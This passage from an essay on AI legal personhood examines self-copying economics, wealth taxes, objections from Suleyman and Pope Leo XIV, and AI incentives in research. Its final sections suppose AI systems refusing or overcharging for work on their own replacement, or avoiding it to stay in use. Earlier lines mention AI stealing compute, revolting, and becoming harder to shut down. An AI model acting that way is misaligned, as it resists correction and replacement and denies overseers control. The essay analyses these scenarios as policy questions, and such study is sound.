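Rights also don't remove every reason to cheat. A system that wants more compute can get some by working and perhaps more by working and stealing. Trade protects people only while they can offer something the system can't take or make more cheaply. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage in some work for longer than many assume, because an AI system's time may be too valuable to spend on that work. Their argument, like Restrepo's about wages, fails if people and AI systems compete for scarce land or energy.

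### Workers who can copy themselves

The most common objection is that free AI systems would copy themselves until they had taken all the jobs and then all the property. Copying would reduce human wages for the work that AI could do, but this would happen even if companies owned every copy. In a 2012 talk, Hanson predicted that human wages would fall too low to live on and that people would live off their investments, as retirees do, but people without investments could not do this.

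Copying itself doesn't always make an AI system rich. Once many suppliers can do the same work, each extra copy earns about what it costs to run. But if a system has a rare skill and each copy earns $2 an hour above its running costs, a million copies working around the clock would make a profit of about $17.5 billion a year, which the system could spend on more chips.

AI systems could also get richer than people by spending less, even if they were no better at investing. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year on their wealth, but people spend four percentage points of that return while AI systems reinvest it all. AI systems that started with 1% of the world's wealth would own half of it after about 124 years.

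Salib and Goldstein would deal with this by taxing large fortunes, whoever owned them. They also argue that faster growth would eventually make up for what AI systems consumed. If AI systems took half of all output, people would break even once the economy was twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would take about 72 years if freeing AI systems raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, or 15 years if it raised growth from 5% to 10%. If the AI systems' share kept rising, people might never break even.

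A country could also limit copying. In 1994, Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who lost out. But he warned that very heavy taxes, or treating emulations as property, might be especially unwise, because groups cut off from the rest of society are more likely to revolt. He extended the warning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

### Opponents of legal standing

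Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, rejects the whole idea. His *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) describes AI systems as "internally hollow", with no feelings or innate preferences, and argues that giving them rights and personhood would make an already immense control problem much harder. He particularly objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that calls the model's moral status uncertain, because he expects a system trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedom. Microsoft won't adopt similar protections, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

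Suleyman's point about control answers Salib and Goldstein, but his denial that AI is conscious doesn't, because they base their case on what AI systems can do and point out that corporations already have these rights. A company can switch off a system it owns as soon as the system does something alarming. If the system had its own property, lawyers and rented chips in another country, stopping it could take a court order. Microsoft makes money from owning AI labour, so Suleyman isn't a neutral judge, but that doesn't change the danger he describes.

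Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring the responsibility of human beings, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). A developer could try to avoid responsibility by setting up a legally independent system with little money, profiting from its work through fees, and leaving anyone it harmed to sue the system instead. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would need rules to prevent this, such as compulsory insurance or continued liability for the developer.

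### What a free system would do about AI research

A free system that cared about money would do AI research whenever research paid best. The leading developer could no longer forbid it to work for rivals, but could pay it for an exclusive contract. In the example above, this would cost at least $50 an hour, so a close rival would find it easier to catch up. The share of AI labour going into research might not change much, since it would still depend on what bidders expected to earn.

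Somebody would also have to pay to create the system. Windfall Trust's article suggests giving developers a share of their systems' earnings. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $10 billion a year after chip costs. A developer that owns the model recovers its money in six months. With a 20% share, that would take two and a half years, and competitors often catch up within months. Developers would therefore fund less research or demand a much larger share, which would leave the system legally free but owing its developer much of what it earns.

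An independent system would also have to decide whether to help build its own replacement. A company that owns both models loses the old one's income but collects the new one's, whereas an independent system might lose its job and get nothing. If a million copies each earn 20 cents an hour after expenses, a successor that displaces them costs them about $1.75 billion a year, so together they might refuse the work or charge that much extra for it. A single copy has no such bargaining power, because the successor will be built with or without its help, so it may as well take the pay. Competition from other models would weaken even a collective refusal.

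Savings would change the decision again, because a system that owned shares in its successor could profit from being replaced. The system's goals would also matter. One that mainly wanted to stay in use would have reason to avoid the research, while one that wanted to cure a disease might pay for a more capable successor if the successor shared that goal. But it would have as much trouble checking its successor's goals as developers have checking those of AI systems now, and might decide that more copies of itself were a safer investment.
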